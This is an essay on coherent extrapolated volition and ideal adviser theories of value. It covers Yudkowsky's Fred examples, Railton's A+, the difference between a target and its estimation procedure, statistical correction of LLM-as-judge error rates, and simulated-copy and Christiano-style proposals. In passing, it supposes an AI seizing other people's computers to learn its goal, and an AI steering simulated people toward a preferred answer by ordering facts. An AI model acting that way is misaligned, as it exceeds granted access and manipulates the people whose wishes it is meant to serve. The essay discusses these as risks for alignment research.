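# Simulation and Approximation in Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and What Each Means for Ideal Adviser Arguments

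## What coherent extrapolated volition and ideal adviser theories propose

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more powerful than any human. The AI would act on what people would jointly want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wants agree. Yudkowsky (2004) set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He thought it was harder to design any lasting goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity than to choose which goal to give it. But a project that solved the technical problems would still fail if it gave the AI a bad task.

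Moral philosophers were working on a similar idea long before CEV. According to ideal adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed, fully rational version of that person would advise the actual person to want. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) placed CEV alongside these theories in a wider family that philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value.

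### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduced the word "volition" with an example in which a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

Giving Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky described the problem in four ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other one; he wanted the diamond and named A only because of a guess; and he would have named B if he had known one simple fact. These descriptions don't settle what a helper should do. The helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside, quietly move the diamond, or let him make his mistake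 and learn from it.

The diamond case is easy because knowing where the diamond is would change Fred so little. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question for him is what the code of a "Friendly AI", one with a goal that is good for humanity, should look like. To answer it, he would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Depending on chance, he might reach different conclusions and write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Yet today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

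Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person. The person would readily agree with a short-distance volition once they heard the explanation, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that people who help others should keep to short distances, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives. He thought different precautions were appropriate for an AI.

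Yudkowsky called the procedure for working out Fred's volition a "dynamic". The AI starts with knowledge about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain or only an approximate model of his mind. It adds what else it knows, such as where the diamond is. It then does "something complicated", in Yudkowsky's phrase, to work out what Fred would want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives an everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade. You took your model of your friend's mind, corrected its information about the refrigerator, and worked out what the corrected version would choose.

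### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky stated the definition "in poetic terms", as a run of eight conditions on what humanity wishes, and then explained each one.

"Knew more" covers plain facts such as the contents of the boxes. "Thought faster" covers conclusions a person would reach with more time or brainpower. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a much simpler way after another week of thought.

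"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting others. An AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI works out that Fred would be horrified at the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He compared the regret Fred would feel after such a change to his regret at opening the wrong box, and suspected that the two would look alike to people who routinely modified themselves.

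The phrase "had grown up farther together" refers to people's influence on one another. What a person will predictably become depends partly on whom they talk to, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate human interactions too, rather than the person someone would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell".

Under two further clauses, the AI should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". When there are several likely answers to what a person or society would come to want, which Yudkowsky called spread, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Coherence isn't decided by majority vote, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%. Arbital's example of a coherent wish is not to be turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would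 share. People would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice alone.

Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

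The last two clauses apply the proposal to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI should count only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count. For example, it has to work out whether Fred would want a given desire counted before it works out what sort of AI he would want. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" refers to the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

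Arbital gives a shorter list of three changes for the individual case: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, together with some greater self-control. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the awkward question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

### CEV as an initial dynamic

Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an "initial dynamic" rather than a form of government. It is a procedure that an AI runs at the start, and its purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Extrapolated humanity might choose a different AI, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or none of these. If people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system should replace itself with something they do want or shut down in an orderly way.

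Yudkowsky's reason was that he distrusted programmers, including himself. People who propose giving an AI a short list of moral principles rarely ask what happens if the list is wrong. Humans have hundreds of drives, he argued, and a machine that faithfully served ten of them would override the rest. A fixed list would also lock in the morality of its time, and later generations may regard some common practice of today as people now regard slavery. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described the alternative as building a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have, rather than programming in a particular normative theory.

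The initial procedure can contain some errors, since people's extrapolated wishes can correct it. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers need to try their best to be perfect but need not succeed. But the first version must already work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, and he allowed that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standards. He also wanted a young AI not to guess if people's extrapolated wishes proved too chaotic to predict. It should instead leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down.

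Yudkowsky revised CEV while writing about it. Two days after he thought the essay was finished, he decided that he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". He moved his rules about how much agreement an action needs into the description of the pleasant future, because rules that demand compromise could make it too hard to reach better rules. Proposals for when to use CEV have also changed. Muehlhauser and Helm described it as a goal for the world's first self-improving AI. Arbital calls it far too complicated for a first attempt and suggests that a project's members might agree on it for their second AI, after building the first for a narrower task.

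### One person's volition and everyone's

In CEV, Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated individual volitions, not countered by strong disagreement. An AI therefore seems to need some answer to what each person would want before it can find where they agree. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson called a single person's extrapolated volition "personal CEV" and argued that working out humanity's CEV might require at least partly working out the CEVs of individuals.

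Personal CEV is not cleanly separable from the rest of the proposal. If people are to grow up farther together, an AI cannot extrapolate Fred first and then Steve, because each would change the other. In one variant, the AI does extrapolate each person separately, by correcting factual errors and allowing for reflection, and the extrapolated people then negotiate over what the AI should do. Either way, personal CEV is the part that resembles the older theories in ethics, since both concern one person and a better-informed version of that person.

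### From informed desires to an ideal adviser

Those theories grew out of a simpler one, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The simpler theory has trouble with cases of ignorance. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something that would benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the case of a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to.

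The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote what may be the first thorough discussion of the problem in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). He argued that a man who never regrets an action may still not have acted for his own good, because some conduct damages a person's desires along with everything else. Someone whose desires have been damaged in this way may stay satisfied permanently, like "a contented pig", and never miss the better life that was open to him. Sidgwick wrote that we could avoid this difficulty by defining a man's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every possible course of action. He would have to foresee them emotionally as well as intellectually, so that he grasped what each outcome would feel like. Sidgwick formulated this view but did not ultimately endorse it.

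John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and having a sense of what it would be like to carry out each plan. In 1979, Richard Brandt described a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts his desires with relevant information. A desire counts as rational if it survives this process or results from it.

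Sobel defends this use of informed desires by arguing that a preference deserves authority when the person understands what the options would really be like. For the same reason, someone testing which ice cream a person likes best would have her clean her palate between flavours. Not every philosopher accepts that cases of ignorance call for an ideal self. Heathwood argues that actual desires are enough to handle the cherry pie case. Eating the pie would be good in itself for the person who craves it, but bad on the whole because the resulting illness would frustrate so many of his other desires.

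Philosophers who appeal to a person's fully informed self have to decide which of its wants determine her good. They cannot simply use what that self wants for itself. Suppose a woman wants to go to the cinema but does not know when the film starts. Looking up the session times would be good for her, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. A theory that equated her good with what that self wants for itself would therefore wrongly leave out looking them up.

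An informed self may also want things that are useless to the actual person, because the two have different needs. Heathwood reports an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who observed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would do him no good.

The usual solution is to treat the informed self as an adviser. Peter Railton developed this approach in *Moral Realism* (1986). He starts with an actual individual, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full information about his own body, mind, circumstances and history, and no defect in reasoning from ends to means. A+ considers what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what he wants now as A+. This resolves the cinema case, because A+ has no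 information left to acquire but may well want to want more if he were back in A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, even with his homesickness. So Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton adds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice. On this view, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

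Connie Rosati, a critic of these accounts, called the informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, reduced the theory to the question of what a person's informed self would have them pursue.

### Idealisation and extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two ways to specify an improved version of a person. Idealisation lists the qualities the improved version has, without having to explain how the person would acquire them. Railton's A+, for example, has complete and vivid knowledge because Railton stipulates it. Extrapolation starts from the actual person and specifies a process of change. The resulting version need not be ideal in any respect. The Fred who has looked inside both boxes is an extrapolated version of Fred, yet he is still ignorant of nearly everything else.

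CEV uses extrapolation, and so do some ideal adviser theories. Brandt's psychotherapy is most naturally read this way, because it starts with a person's actual desires and puts them through a process. Railton suggested that extrapolation could in principle reach the ideal adviser, A+, through a long series of small changes in belief, since people have fairly definite ideas about how a small change would alter someone's desires. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he conceded was "a big 'if'".

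Muehlhauser and Williamson tested personal CEV against well-known objections to ideal advisers, including that a person's idealised versions may disagree and that an adviser's own experiences may distort its judgement. A commenter replied that those objections assume advisers much like human beings, and that an efficient procedure for estimating what people would want might never simulate such an adviser. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether an AI could compute CEV only by running detailed simulated copies of people, or could use estimates of their extrapolated values that require less computation. Each procedure must then be checked separately to see which objections still apply.

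## The quantity to be estimated and the means of estimating it

Whether an AI would have to run simulated copies of people depends partly on what it is trying to find out. A value-extrapolation procedure is a computation the AI uses to estimate a fact, namely what a person would want under the stated changes. Similarly, pollsters want to know the result on election day, and a telephone survey is one of several ways to estimate it.

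Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2004, but mostly in his answers to readers' questions at the end of the essay, so a reader who stops at the definition of CEV could easily mistake his description of what the AI should estimate for instructions on how to estimate it.

### What the AI is meant to approximate

One reader asked whether the AI would treat the volitions of present and past humans as a data set and look for trends to extend. Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking of a model of each individual mind, "in as much detail as necessary" to guess the effects of changes such as knowing more and thinking faster. He explained that the AI would be approximating an idealised version of what would happen if someone could insert new knowledge into your mind, have you think for a year, or see what you believed after fifty years of growing up.

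"In as much detail as necessary" requires enough accuracy but doesn't specify how much detail that takes. Yudkowsky thought that most fine details of a person might not matter. They might only make the outcome harder to predict, or fit too poorly with other people's details to affect what humanity jointly wants. The person imagined as upgraded is the real one, so even a simulated copy with the same new knowledge and the same year to think would give only an estimate, which could be wrong if the copy lacked some trait that would have changed the person's mind.

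Another reader asked how accurate and detailed the extrapolation had to be. Yudkowsky answered that he had described a detailed extrapolation of individual minds and their interactions because "I am defining what I wish to approximate". The AI would work out a range of possible outcomes for the whole population. If people wanted only a limited set of emergency measures from it, the extrapolation would not need much detail. Even very crude models of present-day people, built from little information, might correctly predict some of what those people would want.

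These answers rule out the reading on which CEV by definition requires a detailed copy of everyone, but they don't show that crude estimates would be good enough. Yudkowsky allowed that the extrapolation might be extremely detailed anyway, and he would have enjoyed knowing that his own choices had counted in it, though he guessed that CEV could work without that. His case for crude models is strongest for emergencies, where nearly everyone would want the same thing. But the initial procedure must also work out what system should replace it, and people's answers to that question would depend on far more learning and reflection.

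### Defining an answer that no one can compute

Separating the target from the procedure helps a programmer only if someone can state the target precisely enough to compute it in principle. Yudkowsky calls such a statement an "effective" specification, and in 2013 he explained the idea with chess. A philosophy student advises a programmer to have her program make good moves. When she asks for more detail, the student says that a good move is wise, well informed and won't later prove to be a mistake. This may all be true, but she can't write code from it. She needs a test that a computer can use to check whether a player has won. She can then define the best move as the one that guarantees the best result however the opponent replies. A computer with unlimited power could find that move by working through every possible continuation.

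Claude Shannon described this exhaustive search in 1950 in *Programming a computer for playing chess*, the first paper on computer chess. According to *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, the search would eventually end, because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could finish it, so Shannon also considered programs that search a limited number of moves ahead and use a formula to estimate the worth of the positions they reach, for example from the balance of pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and it did so without performing the exhaustive search that defines perfect play.

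A definition of this kind shows that its author understands what the computation has to do. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine either player's next move. *Unbounded analysis* explains that Poe lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves, and that more computing power would not have helped him without it.

Mathematicians often define numbers that they cannot calculate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on a personal blog, draws this comparison to explain a proposal related to CEV by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Under that proposal, an AI's goals would be whatever a mathematical model of one human brain settled on after centuries of reflection in a specified environment. The essay likens this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), a short and exact definition of a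 number that would be very hard to compute exactly. The hope is that an AI could approximate the brain's conclusion without anyone having to wait centuries.

People can also agree on a precisely stated question while disagreeing about its answer. In an example from Arbital, two scientists disagree about the electron's mass. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would accept a number halfway between. They might still agree to build an AI that works out the mass by weighing the evidence using probability theory and favouring simpler hypotheses. Arbital describes a hope that CEV could allow a similar agreement between people who disagree about morality, but only if programmers can give the AI "an actual computable question" in place of a word such as "right".

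By that standard CEV is unfinished, because its definition, unlike the rules of chess, leaves choices open. Yudkowsky's examples of upgrades include a year of thought and fifty years of growing up, but the definition doesn't specify which to use or in what order. When another reader asked what would force people's volitions to agree, Yudkowsky answered that nothing should. But he was willing to let the AI vary how far it extrapolated, and try two orders of evaluation, to look for a version that produced agreement. According to Arbital, even "know more" is a complicated term that depends on values.

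*Unbounded analysis* describes a programmer who writes the parts of a chess program that display the board and accept moves, and uses random numbers as a placeholder for how good each move is. When she gets round to writing the part that evaluates moves, she finds that she has no idea how. The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" could turn out to be a gap of this kind in CEV.

### Why no one can check an extrapolated verdict

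Even a complete specification of CEV would not let programmers check its estimates the way they can check a chess program. A bad chess program loses games, and when only a few pieces are left, a computer can finish the exhaustive search and compare the program's moves with perfect play. But if an AI estimates what Fred would want after fifty years of growing up, nobody can compare the estimate with Fred's actual verdict, because that version of Fred does not exist.

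Some parts of the work can be tested. A model of Fred should at least predict the moral judgements he makes today. Yudkowsky relied on this when he considered whether human judgement might depend on something no machine can reproduce. If it did, he wrote, the attempt would fail early and harmlessly, because the AI would find that it could not predict people. An AI could also test its predictions about small changes. It could predict that Fred will ask for box B once he knows where the diamond is, then tell him and see what he does. Testing its predictions about the hunter-gatherer Fred's views on AI design would require spending years educating him, and even then the AI would observe only one of the people he might have become.

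The AI could explain its conclusions to people and ask whether they agree, but this works only for conclusions they could follow. Yudkowsky also opposed it because he guessed that CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, since they should work out their own philosophies.

Yudkowsky's own suggestion for a final check was a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might catch a disaster, but Yudkowsky saw that a judge's horror would not show that the AI had made a mistake. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even some abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital makes the same point with ancient Greeks who build a CEV system, look at its output and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in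 battle. They lose the benefit of having asked if they override it, but if they refuse to look, an error in their code might turn the world into paperclips.

Some results would be suspicious whatever one thinks about moral progress. According to Arbital, if an AI reported that people have no coherent wish to avoid being turned into paperclips, that would suggest a bad method of extrapolation. This check works because people are already confident of the answer, so it can't tell a good estimate from a bad one on questions where they need the AI's help. Repeating such checks can also be misleading. If a project had to redefine CEV a dozen times before the output looked acceptable, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested a limit of three attempts.

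### Spread, muddle and distance

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, but a person's extrapolated volition may have no single value of this kind. Yudkowsky used three measures to describe such cases, and expected to replace them once he had a better theory.

An extrapolation has spread when it has several likely outcomes, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Yudkowsky gave three possible reasons for spread: the outcome may depend on quantum randomness, on facts that are fixed but unknown, or on a calculation too large to carry out. For an AI with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power, only quantum randomness would remain. Spread in his sense therefore depends on both the person and the extrapolation procedure. An AI that used a cruder model of a person should find more spread in that person's volition, even if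 the person had not changed.

More extrapolation can increase or reduce spread. If you have not decided what kind of person you want to be, that uncertainty could affect many later choices. But someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if you gave them one but would complain if you didn't. In Arbital's more realistic example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Behavioural economists have produced such circular preferences in experiments. An AI could know exactly what this person would choose from every pair and still find no favourite, so better prediction would not remove the muddle. Arbital suggests that the AI could offer all three at once, or work out what the person would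 ask for after learning about the circle. It could also let them choose their own topping and make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

Yudkowsky used "distance" both for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person it belongs to and for how firm the AI's steps to its conclusion were. A volition that is distant in the first sense can still be highly predictable, at least in principle. For example, everyone who received a certain education might come to hold the same view, however strange it would seem to them now.

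The AI should leave options open where spread is large, require stronger grounds for action as distance grows, and give muddled wishes less weight, both for and against a proposal. The ban on guessing when the result is too chaotic fits Yudkowsky's general rule that nobody should force an AI to give a confident answer after it has found its method inadequate.

These precautions make a rough estimate safer, as long as the AI knows how rough it is. An AI with a poor model of Fred and a realistic measure of its uncertainty would mostly leave his options open. If it mistook the same model for an accurate one, it would find little spread and act on its estimate.

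A better procedure may also have no common answer to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to treating alignment as a search for humanity's hidden goal, and describes CEV as perhaps the most perfect form of that idea. It argues that people instead have the detailed morality of their own culture. Yudkowsky had accepted that the AI might find that humanity wants nothing in the required sense. The target can still be separated from the procedure, since an AI can check whether people's extrapolated wishes agree without assuming that they do. But the AI would need to be accurate enough to tell real disagreement from its own errors.

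### Predicting a population

Readers often asked what would happen if an AI could model people only through simulations so detailed that the simulations were themselves people. Yudkowsky replied that avoiding such simulations might limit how well the AI could predict individuals, but that humanity's joint volition might still be tractable. For example, an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that, in a perfect one, between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He thought this might be enough to write CEV's successor.

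Yudkowsky did not derive these figures, but the reasoning is familiar from statistics. A predictor that often misjudges individuals can still give a good estimate for a large group if its designers know how often it is wrong. An example with invented numbers, not his, shows how this works and how it can fail.

Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people would agree with a proposition after extrapolation, and that a predictor correctly classifies 70% of those who would agree and 70% of those who would not. It correctly counts 56 of the 80 who would agree and wrongly counts 6 of the 20 who would not, so it estimates 62% agreement. Anyone who knows the error rate can correct this underestimate. The predictor would give 30% if nobody agreed and 70% if everybody did, a range of 40 points. Its estimate of 62% is 32 points above the bottom of that range, and dividing 32 by 40 gives the true figure of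 80%.

Now suppose that the predictor is right about only 65% of people on each side, but its designers still believe the figure is 70%. It counts 52 of the 80 and 7 of the 20, for a total of 59%. The designers subtract 30 and divide by 40 as before, and get 72.5%. If they had known the real accuracy, they would have subtracted 35, divided by 30 and recovered 80%.

A larger sample would not help the designers if they have the predictor's accuracy wrong, because it would only narrow the range around the wrong number. If they have the accuracy right and the predictor's errors about different people are independent, a random sample of about 24,000 people is enough to put the corrected figure within two points of the truth with 99% confidence. With the wrong accuracy, the same sample would give them 99% confidence in a range from about 70.5% to 74.5%.

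Statisticians call this calculation the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Let p be the share of answers that the grader marks as correct, q₁ the share of correct answers that it accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The corrected estimate is

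(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The two accuracy rates are usually unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a set of answers that humans have also graded. In one of their examples, narrowing the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 such answers.

A CEV project would have no equivalent set of known answers, because nobody knows what even one person would want after the full extrapolation. The designers therefore couldn't measure whether the predictor is right about 70% of people or 65%. They might instead measure its accuracy on people's present choices and assume it is equally accurate about their extrapolated ones.

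Experience with language models suggests that this would be risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when evaluators use one set of error rates to correct the grades given to two different models. He measured a grader's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On a set of biology questions, one grader scored about 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Fiedler found a case in which shared error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

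The correction divides by the grader's quality, so any mistake about the error rates has a larger effect when the grader is weak. In the invented example, the predictor's lower accuracy moved its report by 3 points, and dividing by 0.4 turned this into an error of 7.5 points. In Fiedler's simulations, as the grader's quality differed more between the two models, the corrected comparison eventually became less accurate than the uncorrected one.

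The step from present choices to extrapolated ones is much larger than the step from one model's answers to another's, and the errors could be lopsided. A predictor built from people's present opinions might underestimate how many would change their minds. Suppose again that 80% would come to agree with a proposition, but the predictor correctly classifies only 45% of them and 70% of the rest. Its estimate is then 42%. A correction that assumes 70% accuracy for both groups lowers the estimate to 30%, so a large majority looks like a minority.

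Yudkowsky worried that a ban on sentient simulations might systematically bias the extrapolation, or stop the AI from working out what people would decide on particular moral questions. He had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

The direction of such errors matters in CEV because the AI acts only where it finds agreement. If it underestimates agreement, it may withhold help that people would have wanted. It could also overestimate agreement, for instance by filling the gaps in its knowledge of each individual with the same assumptions about a typical person. People's volitions would then look more alike than they are, and the AI might impose a consensus that does not exist.

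## Idealising a person by running simulated copies

One way to reduce such errors is to model each person in more detail. The most detailed kind of model is a simulated copy, which thinks and reacts as the person would. An AI could give a copy of Fred the knowledge and the time to think that Fred lacks, and then find out what the copy wants. In a 2013 comment, Yudkowsky described this kind of extrapolation as "surgery followed by prediction", meaning that the AI alters a model of the person and then predicts how the altered model would behave.

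### From a model of Fred to a verdict

The AI first needs a model of Fred's mind. Its designers have to decide which moment of his life to model, since Fred at twenty and Fred at sixty may want different things, and so may Fred before and after a quarrel with Steve. They also have to decide what to leave out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. One reason to omit it is that hunger can make a person less charitable and less able to think clearly. But people's sympathy for those who suffer depends partly on their own capacity to suffer, so omitting hunger could make the model less sympathetic. A compromise would be a model that gets hungry but makes no decisions until it has eaten. Each option assumes something about what good moral thinking requires, so the designers would be making ethical choices that looked like technical ones.

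Once the model exists, a computer can copy it as easily as any other file. The designers still have to choose how many copies to make, whether the copies have company, and whether they know they are simulations. A copy that discovers it is in a simulation might start to care more about simulated people than the real Fred does.

Next the AI adds knowledge. Inserting a fact into the copy's memory might work for the location of a diamond, but it would work less well for the design of an AI, because Fred is a hunter-gatherer and lacks the concepts to understand it. The AI would have to rewrite much of what the copy already believes or put it through years of lessons.

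A copy that learns only true facts can still reach different views depending on how it learns them. Suppose the AI is working out what Fred would want done about Steve. If it first tells a copy of Fred about the injuries Steve has caused, the copy may have made up its mind by the time it learns that Steve was beaten as a child, and may hear this as an excuse. If the copy learns about the beatings first, it might see the injuries as part of a sad history. The AI also has to choose between showing the copy a written summary and letting it talk to the people Steve hurt.

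An AI aiming for a particular answer could probably get it from many people by choosing the order in which it presents the facts, without lying. An honest AI has a milder version of the same problem, because it must also choose an order. It could try several and check whether the copies agree, but even ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. The copy's answer would not mean much unless Railton's condition that the order should make no difference held at least roughly.

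The AI then runs the copy forward for a year, fifty years or some other period, in surroundings that the designers must also choose. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that its author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so even these details could affect the result. The essay objects that the method replaces the question of what is right, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has strong intuitions.

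Finally, the AI has to get a judgement out of the copy. It should ask what the copy would want if it were back in Fred's position, for the reasons Railton gave. But a copy that resents fifty years of confinement might lie, and even a sincere copy can be wrong about its own values, just as Fred is wrong about why he wants to kill Steve. The AI could inspect the copy's mind instead of questioning it, but then it needs a theory of which parts of a mind are its values. In a 2013 comment, Yudkowsky warns that altering people and running them forward may not be enough, because an AI needs consistent goals, while an accurate model of how a human makes decisions would be "highly messy".

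Muehlhauser and Williamson avoid some of these choices, such as which moment in a person's life represents the real person, by having the AI simulate many copies. The AI extrapolates the copies from different starting times and along different paths of development. One copy might start from Fred at twenty and spend years studying, while another starts from Fred at fifty and travels. Some of the copies then vote and bargain on the person's behalf.

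The designers still have to decide which starting times and paths to include. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of the lives open to a person would drive them insane, choosing at random would produce mostly insane copies. They also expect the method to need fairly accurate simulations, which might have moral claims of their own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say AI developers should avoid both mistreating such systems and building systems that threaten humanity.

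### A goal defined by a simulated person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses a simulated person to define an AI's entire goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what it should value, instead of a list of values. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

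The definition starts with detailed measurements of one person's brain. It then selects the simplest mathematical model that fits them by searching through all possible models. No real computer could finish this search, just as none could finish Shannon's exhaustive search in chess. The definition then places the modelled person at an imaginary computer with unlimited power. Christiano expected the person to begin by creating a pleasant place to live and some company, perhaps copies of themselves or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. After as many centuries of work as they need, they enter a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

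The AI's behaviour can affect the number because the simulated person has enough computing power to work out how the AI behaves, by simulating it if necessary. The person can then enter a high number only if the AI behaves well.

Christiano's AI only has to reason about what the person would enter, without running the simulation. People can already do some of this reasoning. Hardly anyone doubts that a decent person, after centuries of reflection, would give a low score to an AI that tortured people. An AI that reasoned as well as people do could reach the same conclusion on modest hardware, or learn it by asking people.

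Even with an exact definition, the AI may be unable to reason in this way. Suppose the programmers replaced the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash, a string of digits that is easy to compute from the measurements but in practice impossible to turn back into them. If the hash were long enough, the definition would still pick out the same person, because a computer with unlimited power could recover the measurements by trying every possibility. The programmers could still predict that this person would condemn torture, because they know whose brain was measured. An AI that had only the definition could not make that prediction, because it could not tell from the hash what the person was like.

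Real brain measurements would give the AI more information than a hash, but it might still need enormous computing power to turn them into a usable model of a person. That could be dangerous, since an AI that does not yet know what the person values might seize other people's computers to find out. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* raises a related objection that Christiano's design seems to require an AI with superhuman power to achieve its goals before it can solve the philosophical problems that determine which goals it should have.

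In Christiano's design, the number that the simulated person enters determines the goal, whereas in CEV a copy of Fred would provide evidence about what the real Fred would want, and a copy that went mad would be bad evidence. Objections to the simulated person's judgement therefore remain even if the AI never runs the simulation. If that person would go mad after three centuries, an AI that correctly predicted this would still have to serve a mad person's goal.

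Choosing the person is another difficulty, because one person's brain would determine the AI's goal for everyone. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls this person a "philosopher-sovereign" and says people would probably disagree fiercely about who it should be. It favours CEV, which has "a more democratic flavor".

### Whether the copy is still the same person

An AI could consider some questions that no human mind can grasp. For a copy of Fred to judge them, the AI would have to enlarge his memory and powers of reasoning, perhaps beyond anything a human brain could support. Those powers are closely tied to his personality, so a large enough redesign might produce a mind that has little in common with Fred. Its wishes would then be a poor guide to what is good for him. As an extreme case, Yudkowsky noted that a programmer could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even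 if it replaced Fred with an imaginary potted plant and interpreted the plant's waving leaves.

The AI cannot easily ask Fred which changes he would accept, because the present Fred does not know what the enlargement would do to him, and a Fred who understood it would already be enlarged. Yudkowsky recognised that the extrapolation must start from Fred's current self and avoid circular reasoning. Fred cannot choose a definition of wisdom by asking what a wiser Fred would choose, because the question already assumes a definition. He can instead ask which definition he would choose if he knew more and thought faster. The resulting Fred can then choose again, while the AI tracks how far each round has taken him from where he began.

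Ordinary life gives this reply some support, since children grow into adults with different values and far greater understanding, and few people conclude that the adult is somebody else. But approval at every step does not prove that the last version speaks for the first. Earlier changes affect how each version judges the next one, so a long series of small, welcome changes could produce almost any result.

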